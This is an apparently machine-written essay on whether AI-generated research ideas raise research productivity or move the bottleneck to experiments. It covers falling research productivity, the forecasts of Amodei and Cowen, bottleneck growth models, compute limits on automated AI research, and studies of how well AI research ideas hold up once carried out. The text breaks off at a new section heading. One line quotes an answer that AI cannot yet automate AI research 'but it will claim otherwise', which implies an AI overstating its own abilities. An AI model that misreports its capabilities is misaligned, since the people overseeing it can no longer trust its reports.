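# Do cheap AI-generated ideas raise research productivity, or move the bottleneck to experiments?

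## Falling research productivity and the rival forecasts for AI

Economists measure research productivity by dividing the growth rate of what the research improves, such as the density of computer chips or the output of a whole economy, by the effective number of researchers working on it. Several economists have found that it has fallen for decades, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. AI systems can now do part of those researchers' work at very low cost. Forecasts of the effect range from a barely visible rise in economic growth to a century's worth of progress in biology in ten years.

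In research, someone picks a question, has an idea about the answer, designs a test and runs it, and then other people adopt the result. For a new drug, the question might be why a certain tumour keeps growing, and the idea might be that blocking a particular protein would stop it. The design is then a molecule and a plan of study, the test is a series of experiments in cells, animals and finally patients, and adoption comes when doctors prescribe the drug. AI has made the first three steps cheap, since they consist largely of reading, reasoning and writing. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimated that the price was falling thirteenfold a year. Testing has become cheap only where a computer can do it, as with a mathematical proof or a piece of software, because a better hypothesis doesn't make a cell culture grow faster. AI's effect on research productivity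 therefore depends heavily on whether ideas were ever the bottleneck, meaning a step that limits the whole process however much the other steps improve.

### Why steady growth takes more and more researchers

The best-known evidence that ideas are scarce comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. The four economists (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb) start from a piece of accounting:

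growth = research productivity × effective number of researchers

If growth holds steady while the number of researchers climbs, each researcher must be contributing less. The main example is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace in 2014 took about 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The fall is larger than the rise because growth slowed by a bit less than half. Research productivity halved about every 13 years in the whole economy, every 10 years in chips, and every 20 years in new drugs.

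Suppose 1,000 researchers produce growth of 2% a year, and their productivity halves every 13 years. After 13 years, the same 1,000 people produce growth of 1%, so keeping it at 2% takes 2,000 researchers. After 26 years it takes 4,000, and after 52 years 16,000. In general, if productivity halves every N years, the number of researchers must double every N years to keep growth constant.

The chip figure is less certain than its fame suggests. In slides for the same work, Bloom and colleagues show productivity falling by anywhere from 5-fold to 347-fold, depending on whose research counts and how progress is measured. A commentary in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* also objects to measuring progress in doublings. One doubling today adds tens of millions of times as much density as a doubling in the early 1970s did, so it is not surprising that it takes more people. Bloom and colleagues partly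 concede this, saying that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The objection doesn't matter for judging AI forecasts, because they are about exponential growth too.

Just to hold economic growth steady, AI researchers would have to double the total research effort every 13 years. That looks easy in headcount, since Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. But a single large increase would raise growth only temporarily. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how fast research productivity falls as the economy becomes more productive implies that a permanent tenfold increase in researchers would eventually leave the economy about twice as productive as it would otherwise have been. For chips, where returns diminish far more slowly, the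 same calculation gives a factor of 100,000. To keep economic growth at double its old rate, research effort would have to keep doubling every six or seven years indefinitely.

The number of "effective researchers" in this accounting is research spending divided by a skilled worker's wage. That spending pays for microscopes, mice and test chips as well as salaries, so an AI that writes hypotheses replaces only part of an effective researcher. To replace a whole one, it would also have to get ideas tested, and either supply the equipment or need less of it.

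Nathan Goldschlag and Adam Ozimek, of the US think tank Economic Innovation Group, doubt that growth has slowed for lack of ideas. They base this on *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which follows US firms over four decades and looks separately at how research leads to patents and how patents lead to productivity growth. Firms now get more patents for each unit of research, and firms whose patents grow faster still see faster productivity growth, about as reliably as before. But the growth that firms have in common, after accounting for patents, has declined. Goldschlag and Ozimek suggest several possible causes: good ideas spreading more slowly from leading firms to the rest, a labour force that grows more slowly, and incumbents who use political connections to fend off rivals. If they are right, AI would add many more ideas to an economy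 that already fails to use the ones it has.

Patents are only a rough measure of ideas, though. Firms may patent more because lawyers advise it, and the number of patents can rise while each one is worth less. Bloom and colleagues measured chip density, crop yields and deaths from disease, which are closer to what people want from research, so both findings could be true.

### Ten times faster in biology

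The most detailed optimistic forecast is in Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, a former biologist, runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. His forecast's timeline begins only once what he calls powerful AI exists. He defines this as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

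He does not expect it to transform everything immediately. He asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster a task goes when one applies more intelligence and changes nothing else, and lists five factors that limit those returns.

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
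- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them, and being cleverer would not help much.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, and a superhuman mind could do so only slightly further.
- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
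- **Physical laws.** Nothing outruns light, and computation needs a minimum of energy.

Most of these limits are tight in the short run and loosen later. An AI that has to wait for animal experiments today might develop a cell-based method that makes many of them unnecessary, or help build a bigger particle accelerator. Amodei describes intelligence that is heavily bottlenecked at first and then "increasingly routes around the other factors", except for physical laws.

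In biology he thinks the detours are short, because he estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in the field. Examples include CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He gives three reasons for thinking that such discoveries could come ten times faster. First, a tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill and not luck. Second, many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Third, the successful projects were often scrappy afterthoughts, so they did not need massive funding. Since he thinks most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, AI could also pursue many at once. At ten times the current rate,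 biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He does not predict a hundredfold increase, because experiments take time and some have to be done in sequence.

Amodei's forecast rests on AI directing experiments as well as generating ideas. The AI would run laboratory robots, or tell people which experiments to do, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. He says people most often misunderstand him as claiming that AI would only analyse data.

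He presents all this as educated guesswork, and his evidence has other possible explanations. The same few people may keep making discoveries because they have the best laboratories. And although CRISPR looks 25 years late in hindsight, many other tools seemed equally plausible at the time, and somebody would have had to test those too. CRISPR supports his argument only if a smarter biologist would have picked it out from these alternatives.

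Amodei has since kept the same timeline but loosened its conditions. In September 2026, after Claude helped find what may be a new gene-editing mechanism, he repeated that AI could cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*), provided it is used in every stage of biomedical research and development (Sina, 2026, *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”*). By November he was bolder, saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Reece, 2026, *Disease relics*). *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the quote comes from a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, and notes that the 2024 timeline was conditional on powerful AI arriving. He was also more cautious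 about the diseases in the 2024 essay, expecting some rare cancers to persist and doubting that medicine could undo the damage in people who already have Alzheimer's.

### Slow institutions, and how little growth comes from R&D

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, is just as impressed by the technology but expects it to raise annual economic growth by only about half a percentage point, which in the United States would mean going from roughly 2% to 2.5%. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) calls the number "very much a guess". Cowen argues that as intelligence becomes more plentiful, progress is increasingly limited by everything else. If AI produced good drug ideas ten times as fast, the limit would become the rate at which the US regulator approves drugs. Government, universities, much of health care and other large parts of the economy adopt new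 methods slowly, and their share of the economy grows as the efficient parts get cheaper. Where people and machines work together, the weakest member of the team can set the pace, and soon that will be the human. He adds that electricity arguably took forty years to spread.

Cowen also rejects the accounting that makes extra researchers look so valuable. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he was not sure that doubling the world's population would make a noticeable difference to growth. Patel objected that growth has jumped before, in the Industrial Revolution and in China after Deng Xiaoping. Cowen answered that growth in the Industrial Revolution was typically about 1.5% a year, and that China started from about $200 a head. His reply addresses the two examples better than the general point, since growth did rise well above its rate during millennia of farming, and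 bottlenecks did not prevent it.

Tyler Cowen's estimate has hardly changed. In August 2023, in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), he guessed a quarter to half a point. In mid-2026, in Sana's podcast interview *Tyler Cowen*, his guess was still half a point. He said he would raise it at once if inefficient institutions adopted AI enthusiastically, which he thinks highly unlikely. In the same interview, he predicted more new biological ideas than anyone will know what to do with, and millions of jobs for people who run the experiments to test them.

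An extra half a percentage point of annual growth would leave the economy only about 16% larger after 30 years than it would otherwise be. Cowen still expects a transformed world, partly because cures for previously incurable diseases barely show up in growth statistics. He thinks medicine will "basically cure everything that kills people" over about 40 years. This is his most direct disagreement with Amodei, who says less than ten. Both accept that for a while ideas will arrive faster than experiments can test them, but they disagree about how quickly AI can ease that bottleneck.

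Other growth forecasts fall between them. Amodei has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, by the economists Moll and Imas (2026), calls that extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggests 4–5%. Anthropic's own scenarios, as given in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), are 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4%, the lowest of which is nearly the same as Cowen's forecast. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the research productivity study, thinks unautomated tasks will slow AI's effects, but that growth could pass 5% if AI eventually takes over nearly all of them. He makes this argument in a 2026 journal article, available in Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic approached him after he had finished the article, and he has been on its payroll since 30 June 2026. The data cannot yet settle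 much. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds only small effects on overall productivity so far.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to bring very fast growth, but they think research will contribute little to it. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they estimate that US labour productivity grew 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and that public and private R&D accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of that, or about a fifth. Around half of the growth came from workers having more capital to work with, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They conclude that an AI that can do ordinary jobs is worth far more than one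 that only does science.

They also doubt that science will be among the first jobs to be automated. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for six of the 14 tasks in an official US job description for medical scientists, and for only one of the five most important. The rest involve things like handling tissue samples or operating instruments. An AI able to do all of that could already do most other people's jobs.

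The one-fifth figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It describes what past research contributed at past levels of effort, and Erdil and Barnett agree that a technology that fully automated research would by itself add at least a few percentage points to growth. The figure also leaves out some of what research did, because it credits capital separately, and much of the new capital consists of machines that somebody first had to invent. Their description of a researcher's working day is harder to dismiss, and it fits Cowen's forecast of millions of people running experiments.

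Erdil's timeline has shortened a little. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, or roughly 2045. In a debate that Patel hosted in November 2026, his median for full automation was 2040. In October 2026, Epoch AI answered "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise" to the question of whether AI can automate AI research, where experiments run on computers.

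## How much faster research goes when AI does only some of the steps

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, including five spent forming ideas. If AI makes that step 100 times faster, it takes two working hours, and the project still takes just over 95 weeks. That saves 4.95% of the time, and even instant ideas would save only 5%. Finishing the project in a tenth of the time would require AI to speed up steps that fill at least 90% of the schedule. Computer scientists use this calculation, called Amdahl's Law, to work out how much faster a whole system gets when one part of it speeds up.

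The example assumes that AI only speeds up the generation of ideas. If most of the other 95 weeks were spent testing ideas that failed, better ideas from AI could save far more than five weeks. The benefit of improving one step therefore depends on how the steps combine, which economists have modelled in very different ways.

### Multiplying the steps or averaging them

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, multiply four stages together:

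research productivity = question generation × idea generation × design generation × testing

Their example is a team looking for a drug that binds to a malfunctioning protein. The lack of such a drug raises the question, the idea is a family of molecules that may contain one, the design stage picks particular candidates from that family, and testing measures whether they bind. If AI doubles the productivity of the first three stages and does nothing for testing, research productivity still rises eightfold. Poor testing lowers the total but doesn't shrink the percentage gain from better ideas.

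Multiplying the stages makes sense if each is measured by its chance of success, since a project has to get through all of them. But a chance cannot exceed 100%. Agrawal and colleagues' formula for the idea stage is an approximation that holds only while the chance of finding a good idea is small, so the gains would run out as AI got better at finding good ideas. They also do not forecast enormous gains. They assume science will still need human judgement for the next decade or so, and would call a rise in economic growth from 2% to 4% transformational.

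Other economists treat research output as an average of the steps, and the result depends heavily on which kind of average they use. They describe the kind of average with the complementarity parameter, θ, which measures how much the steps depend on one another. The lower θ is, the more the weakest step limits output. The table shows how output changes when a project has two equally important steps, both starting at 1, and only one improves.

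| How the steps combine | θ | One step 100 times better | One step infinitely better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | – | 100 | no limit |
| Ordinary average | 1 | 50.5 | no limit |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 10 | no limit |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Weakest step only | −∞ | 1 | 1 |

The harmonic mean is the average behind Amdahl's Law. It suits work in which each step takes time and the delays add up.

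In 1967, the economist William Baumol described how slow parts hold back fast ones, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. This effect is why, as Cowen points out, slow-changing industries take up a growing share of the economy. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, gives computing as the extreme case. Over five decades, the computation a dollar buys has grown about 10^17-fold, while the productivity of the whole economy has roughly tripled. Americans now spend far more on restaurant meals, which cooks and waiters produce much as they did 50 years ago, than on computers.

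In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this to AI, looking at tasks instead of industries. In their model, machines gradually take over the tasks involved in producing goods and those involved in producing ideas. Summarising the result in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) say that the remaining human tasks can hold growth back, but that growth can still explode if AI takes over all the tasks of both kinds.

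### How fast research could go with infinitely capable AI

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses this approach to put numbers on what Amodei called the marginal returns to intelligence. He imagines a laboratory that has a fixed budget and divides it as well as possible between people and machines. Apart from how good the machines are, three numbers matter:

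- **θ**, for which he mostly uses −1, the harmonic mean.
- **The automation share**, the fraction of research tasks that machines do. Machines here include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI.
- **The machine share of spending, s**, the fraction of the budget that goes on anything other than people. US and OECD figures suggest about one third, though much of that pays for buildings and materials.

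When θ is −1 and the laboratory divides its budget well, tasks that take a third of the money also cause a third of the delay. Suppose machines do those tasks and become infinitely good at them, while people keep doing all the others. Removing a third of the delay makes research 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also move the money it spent on the machines' tasks to the remaining ones, which makes those 1.5 times as fast too. Together, these changes make research 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast, or (1 − s)^(−2) times as fast if the machines' tasks take a share s of the budget.

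Each of the other ceilings is also 1 divided by the square of the fraction of the original delay that remains.

| What infinitely capable machines do | Delay left | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All of today's machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| Those plus 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| Those plus 50% of human tasks | 1/3 | 9 times |
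| Those plus 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

The figure of 1.44 is more realistic than 2.25, because better AI does not make a centrifuge run faster. For the same reason, 225 is too high. If AI took over 90% of human tasks but half of today's machine tasks stayed as they are, the maximum would be about 18.

The table also shows that the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. To make research ten times faster, AI has to take over roughly half of human researchers' tasks, however intelligent it is. If it took over 60% of them, machines would need to be about 100 times more productive than now, and at 80% only about ten times. Amodei's forecast for biology is therefore possible in Benjamin Jones's model, but only if AI does much of the physical work. Directing people, which Amodei also counts, would not be enough, because an experiment that a person carries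 out on an AI's instructions is still a human task in the model.

All these figures describe the initial jump in speed. If ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips and for the economy as a whole, the long-run effect on growth is smaller.

### How well anyone knows θ

The value of −1 comes from a 2019 study of hundreds of fields of science and technology by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. They compared teams with different members and estimated how the members' abilities combined to produce the team's results. θ was below zero in every field, and about −1 in the typical one.

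They measured differences between people, though, and Benjamin Jones applies the result to differences between machines and people, saying the same principles apply. But a weak co-author and a slow experiment may hold back a project in different ways. Colleagues can check a weak co-author's work or take some of it over, but they can't speed up an experiment that has to wait for mice to age. θ for AI could therefore be even lower than −1. It could also be higher, if AI finds ways to do without the slow step.

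Small differences in θ have large effects when AI does most of the work. If AI takes over 90% of human tasks, the ceiling of 225 becomes about 58 at θ = −2 and 3,375 at θ = −1/2. The ceiling for today's machine tasks changes much less, from 2.25 to 1.8 at θ = −2 or 3.4 at θ = −1/2. The model's estimates are therefore fairly reliable for AI that helps with a few steps, but very unreliable for AI that does nearly everything.

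Benjamin Jones also argues from experience. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis by hand would take him a lifetime, and a computer does it in a minute, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, solved an important problem in biology but left most of the steps in designing a drug still to be done. These examples are good evidence that making one step nearly effortless does not make everything fast. They are less useful for measuring θ, because the questions have also become harder, and progress might have slowed much more without computers.

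A direct measurement would be better. Benjamin Jones suggests listing the tasks in a particular kind of research, varying how much AI helps with each one, and seeing how the result changes. He expects the results to differ widely across kinds of research. Superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software, where the work is nearly all thinking, but might speed up drug development or particle physics only modestly.

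### From the laboratory to the economy

Faster research in a few fields would not speed up the economy by the same amount, because the economy also averages over its parts. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume that bottlenecks are even tighter in the economy than in research, equivalent to a θ of about −2.3. On that assumption, infinite productivity in all the tasks that software now does would raise GDP by only about 1%, since software makes up about 2% of GDP. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by 18%, or by 50% if θ were −1.

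These are one-off gains. In Jones and Tonetti's model of growth over time, higher output pays for more research, which improves the machines, which then take over more tasks. In an early version of their paper, which Agrawal and colleagues quote, AI that continued the historical pattern of automation would leave output 4% above trend after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. Later figures differ slightly. The version of 29 March 2026 has income 13% above trend in 2060, with growth reaching only 2.5% a year by 2075. Charles Jones's slides from May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), have income about 15% above trend in 2060.

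In Jones and Tonetti's other scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth would then approach 10% a year by 2040 and income would become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always needed people. No economy can have infinite income, so this result means that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it. Their work therefore supports a forecast of slow growth only while automation continues at roughly its usual pace.

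Jones and Tonetti use US history to argue that the number of automated tasks matters. They estimate that 87% of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if businesses had stopped automating new tasks that year and only improved the machines they already had. But they asked ChatGPT which tasks people had automated and when, and they call this measurement "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers improve at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half the rate they got from ChatGPT, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

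Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the design of the model. Because the model has a single stock of ideas that improves every task, it cannot represent AI that specifically improves AI, or companies that aim their research at their bottlenecks. It also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human labour force, and bases its parameters on historical data, although AI may make research more efficient. The objection about bottlenecks is weaker than the others, because companies have always had good reasons to automate their most expensive tasks, and the historical data already include the results. Leaving out digital workers is a more serious problem, because slow-growing human labour is what limits growth in the model.

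Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's model but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The disagreement is almost entirely about robots. Jones and Tonetti list jobs that people will probably still do for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any such job that growth requires, after which energy and other physical limits would mainly constrain growth. Bayesian Investor bases that date mostly on rapid progress in cognitive tasks and assumes that progress will extend to physical ones.

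### When bottlenecks fail to stop an explosion

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, conclude that automation could have a much larger effect, with each round of progress coming faster than the one before. They model several research sectors in which automation strengthens two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when better software helps engineers design chips and better chips help programmers. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Progress accelerates if the two loops together are stronger than diminishing returns, the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

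In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulated economy reaches a singularity, meaning growth that accelerates without limit, within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

Benjamin Jones's formula shows why the speed of automation could make such a difference. With θ at −1 and infinitely capable machines, halving the tasks left to people raises the ceiling fourfold. If people's share of the tasks halved every year, the ceiling would therefore quadruple every year, even though there would always be a bottleneck. If automation stopped with 3% of tasks left to people, the ceiling would stop rising too. The simulation starts from fully automated software research, so it isn't evidence that full automation will happen soon.

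Davidson and colleagues agree with Jones and Tonetti more than their headline results suggest. Both groups find that growth can explode if automation is fast and nearly complete, and that a permanent set of human tasks can limit it. They differ mainly on the pace of automation they consider realistic.

### Whether AI research will run out of chips

Such a loop is most likely to start in AI research, because researchers can test an idea, such as a better way to train a model, on computer chips, without cells, animals or patients. But chips are expensive, and AI companies already devote much of their computing power to experiments. If a company replaced 1,000 researchers with a million automated ones without adding chips, each would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments as each researcher had before.

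People who expect an explosion reply that better researchers would waste fewer experiments, learn more from small ones and find cheaper ways to run them. Economists can frame the dispute as a question about θ, which measures how easily researchers can substitute for chips. Suppose experiment compute takes half of a company's research budget. At θ = −1, unlimited free researchers would make its research at most twice as fast, or four times as fast if the company could spend the salaries it saved on more chips. If θ is above zero, researchers can substitute for chips well enough that the speedup has no ceiling.

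In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four leading AI companies to estimate whether researchers can substitute for compute. They found that the two were substitutes when they counted each company's total research compute, but complements when they adjusted for the size of the most advanced models. The second result implies that a shortage of chips would hold back even a huge number of automated researchers.

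The answers differ because the models have grown along with the supply of chips. A company with 100 times as many chips can run 100 times as many experiments of the old size. But if its best model also takes 100 times as much compute to train, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. Compute therefore looks abundant in total but scarce once adjusted for the size of the best model. The right measure depends on how well results from small models predict results in large ones. With only four companies and about a decade of data, neither estimate is precise enough to rule out the other.

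The most direct evidence from 2026 comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues including Whitfill and Wu. They ask whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without more people or chips. That would require a 1% improvement in the efficiency of AI algorithms to raise the pace of further improvements by more than 1%. They estimate that this would happen only if AI research became at least 15% more productive for each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of how capable AI models are. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents came out, and they think it is rising.

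So the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though the estimate is rough. Engineers' reports of faster work may also be a poor guide to how fast research moves, since someone who writes code in half the time can still spend days waiting for an experiment to finish. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how much of their research spending goes to people, data, experiments and running AI models as researchers. With those figures, outsiders could estimate how much experiment compute limits research.

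## Whether AI-generated ideas are good enough to save experiments

Choosing ideas better lets a laboratory run fewer tests that fail, which saves a lot of time if failures take up most of a project. Having more ideas only gives it more to test. AI companies often advertise both more ideas and better-chosen ones, but a system can be very good at producing ideas and bad at predicting which will work.

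### Cheap prediction

In their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb describe AI as a fall in the price of prediction. They define prediction as using available information to fill in missing information. When something gets cheaper, people use more of it, and whatever they use alongside it becomes more valuable. Cheaper prediction therefore makes data more valuable, and also judgment, the ability to decide what an outcome is worth. An AI model may predict that a molecule will block a tumour protein and also harm the liver, but somebody still has to decide how much liver damage is acceptable in a cancer drug.

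Failed experiments may be the most valuable data, but scientists rarely publish them, so a model trained only on journal articles has little information about what didn't work. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 experiment in which chemists trained a model on their own unpublished failures. The model then chose better conditions for making new crystals than experienced chemists did.

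In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) apply cheap prediction to research in a model they call prioritized search. Suppose a molecule can contain or lack each of 30 building blocks, which gives 2^30, or about a billion, possible molecules. A predictive model assigns each one a probability of success, and a chemist tests them from the most likely down. The search ends with the first success, or when the next candidate isn't worth the cost of testing. If a success is worth $1 million and a test costs $20,000, a candidate needs at least a 2% chance of success to be worth testing.

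Better predictions move good candidates up the list, so the chemist is more likely to find one and needs fewer tests to find it. In the model, no bad candidate passes the test. That is optimistic for drugs, since many that work in cells fail in patients.

### How many tests a better hit rate saves

If every idea has the same chance of success, the expected number of tests per success is 1 divided by the hit rate, the fraction of tested ideas that succeed. Raising the hit rate from 1% to 11% cuts that number from 100 to about 9, but adding a million ideas with the same 1% hit rate leaves it at 100.

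The 1% is only an illustration, but 11% of OpenAI's AI-designed proteins did attach to their targets, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). Proteins that bind to a target, called binders, are a common starting point for drugs. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives higher figures for Claude and puts the usual rate in the field at 10–15%.

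| | Hit rate | Expected tests per success | Tests for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 1% | 100 | 299 |
| Usual in protein design | 10–15% | 7–10 | 19–29 |
| OpenAI's designs | 11% | 9 | 26 |
| Claude's designs | 22–35% | 3–5 | 7–13 |

OpenAI's result roughly matches what protein designers already achieve, so it doesn't show a saving of 91 tests. Claude's result would save roughly half the tests or more. Two outside firms made and tested Claude's proteins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, and its designs included a binder for 14 of 15 targets. But some targets are much easier than others, and the 10–15% figure comes from other people's projects. A fair comparison would give AI and human designers the same targets and the same number of tests.

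Good candidates also cost money. Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target, according to its *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026). If a team wanted only one binder, avoiding four or five tests would cover the full $10,000 only if each test cost more than about $2,000. The larger saving is probably in labour, because the design work used to take a specialist weeks or months. Anthropic has since made the design software about four times faster on average. But Anthropic calls a strong binder "just the first step" towards a drug, as quoted in pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*.

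A better hit rate can also lead to more testing. In the example of the $1 million drug and the $20,000 test, a success would cost $2 million on average at a 1% hit rate, so the laboratory would run no tests. At 11%, a success would cost about $180,000, so the laboratory would run about nine tests. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022), in *Superhuman Science*, conclude that better prediction can raise or lower the demand for testing, depending on the type of innovation.

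The calculation also assumes that candidates fail independently. If 100 molecules all rest on the same mistaken theory of a disease, they will all fail for the same reason. This is a risk with AI, because when Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses, the models converged on similar ones.

### What happened when experts carried out AI ideas

A protein design is a narrow kind of idea that a laboratory can score with one measurement. The best evidence on broader research ideas comes from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). Si, Yang and Hashimoto, at Stanford University, paid 49 AI researchers to write one proposal each on better ways to prompt language models. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Another AI model put all the proposals into the same style, and 79 experts scored them without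 knowing which ones the AI system had written.

On average, the experts rated the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily be chance. The human ideas were not the researchers' best. Of the 49 researchers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the researchers ranked their ideas at about the top 43% of their own past ideas.

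The AI system was much worse at producing varied ideas and at choosing among them. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it wrote on each topic were distinct. When the group asked AI models to tell the highest-rated ideas from the lowest-rated, the best model agreed with the experts 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts agreed with one another only 56% of the time, so there was little consensus for a model to match.

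Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 experts to test which ideas worked. Each expert received one idea at random, 24 of them from the AI and 19 from people, and spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another panel of experts then scored the finished projects, again without knowing whether the ideas came from the AI or from people.

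| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. With 43 projects, the study can show that their scores fell further than those of the human ideas, but not that they ended up worse. The scores seem to have fallen mainly because the first reviewers often assumed a method would work, while the second panel could see whether it had.

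Part of the fall may be luck, because ideas that happen to get generous first scores tend to get lower ones the second time. The 24 AI ideas averaged 6.0 for effectiveness before anyone carried them out, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the 2024 study. But even from 5.5, the drop to 4.1 would be much larger than any change in the human ideas' scores.

Scores given before the projects were carried out were only weakly related to scores given afterward, which is the most important result for saving experiments. Experienced researchers could not reliably tell from a proposal how the project would turn out, so their rankings would have saved few tests. These results cover one kind of AI research, and the ideas came from a model released in mid-2024, which today's models far surpass.

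### Using test results to choose the next ideas

The group later automated the experiments too. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns a written idea into code, runs it and returns a score. The group gave AI models two tasks: training a small model to solve maths problems, and training a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. After each round, the software gave the models the scores of earlier ideas and prompted them for improvements and new ideas.

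Within ten rounds, accuracy on the maths problems rose from 48% to 69.4%, just above the best student in a Stanford course that set the same task (68.8%). On the speed task, training time fell from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best entry in a public contest took only 2.1 minutes. Much of the difference is probably because the contest drew on many people's improvements over a long period, while the students were completing a course assignment.

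The group also compared this search with just asking for more ideas. Over the first three rounds of the speed task, the search that used earlier results did clearly better with the same number of ideas. AI can therefore get more out of each experiment when it learns from the previous ones. The search still needed hundreds of experiments, which is practical when each is a short run on a few chips, but not when each takes 103 hours of an expert's time.

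Training a model directly on the scores worked less well. It improved the model's average idea but not its best one, which usually matters more to a researcher. This happened because the model converged on a few simple changes that were easy to get running.

### Ideas and execution in economics papers

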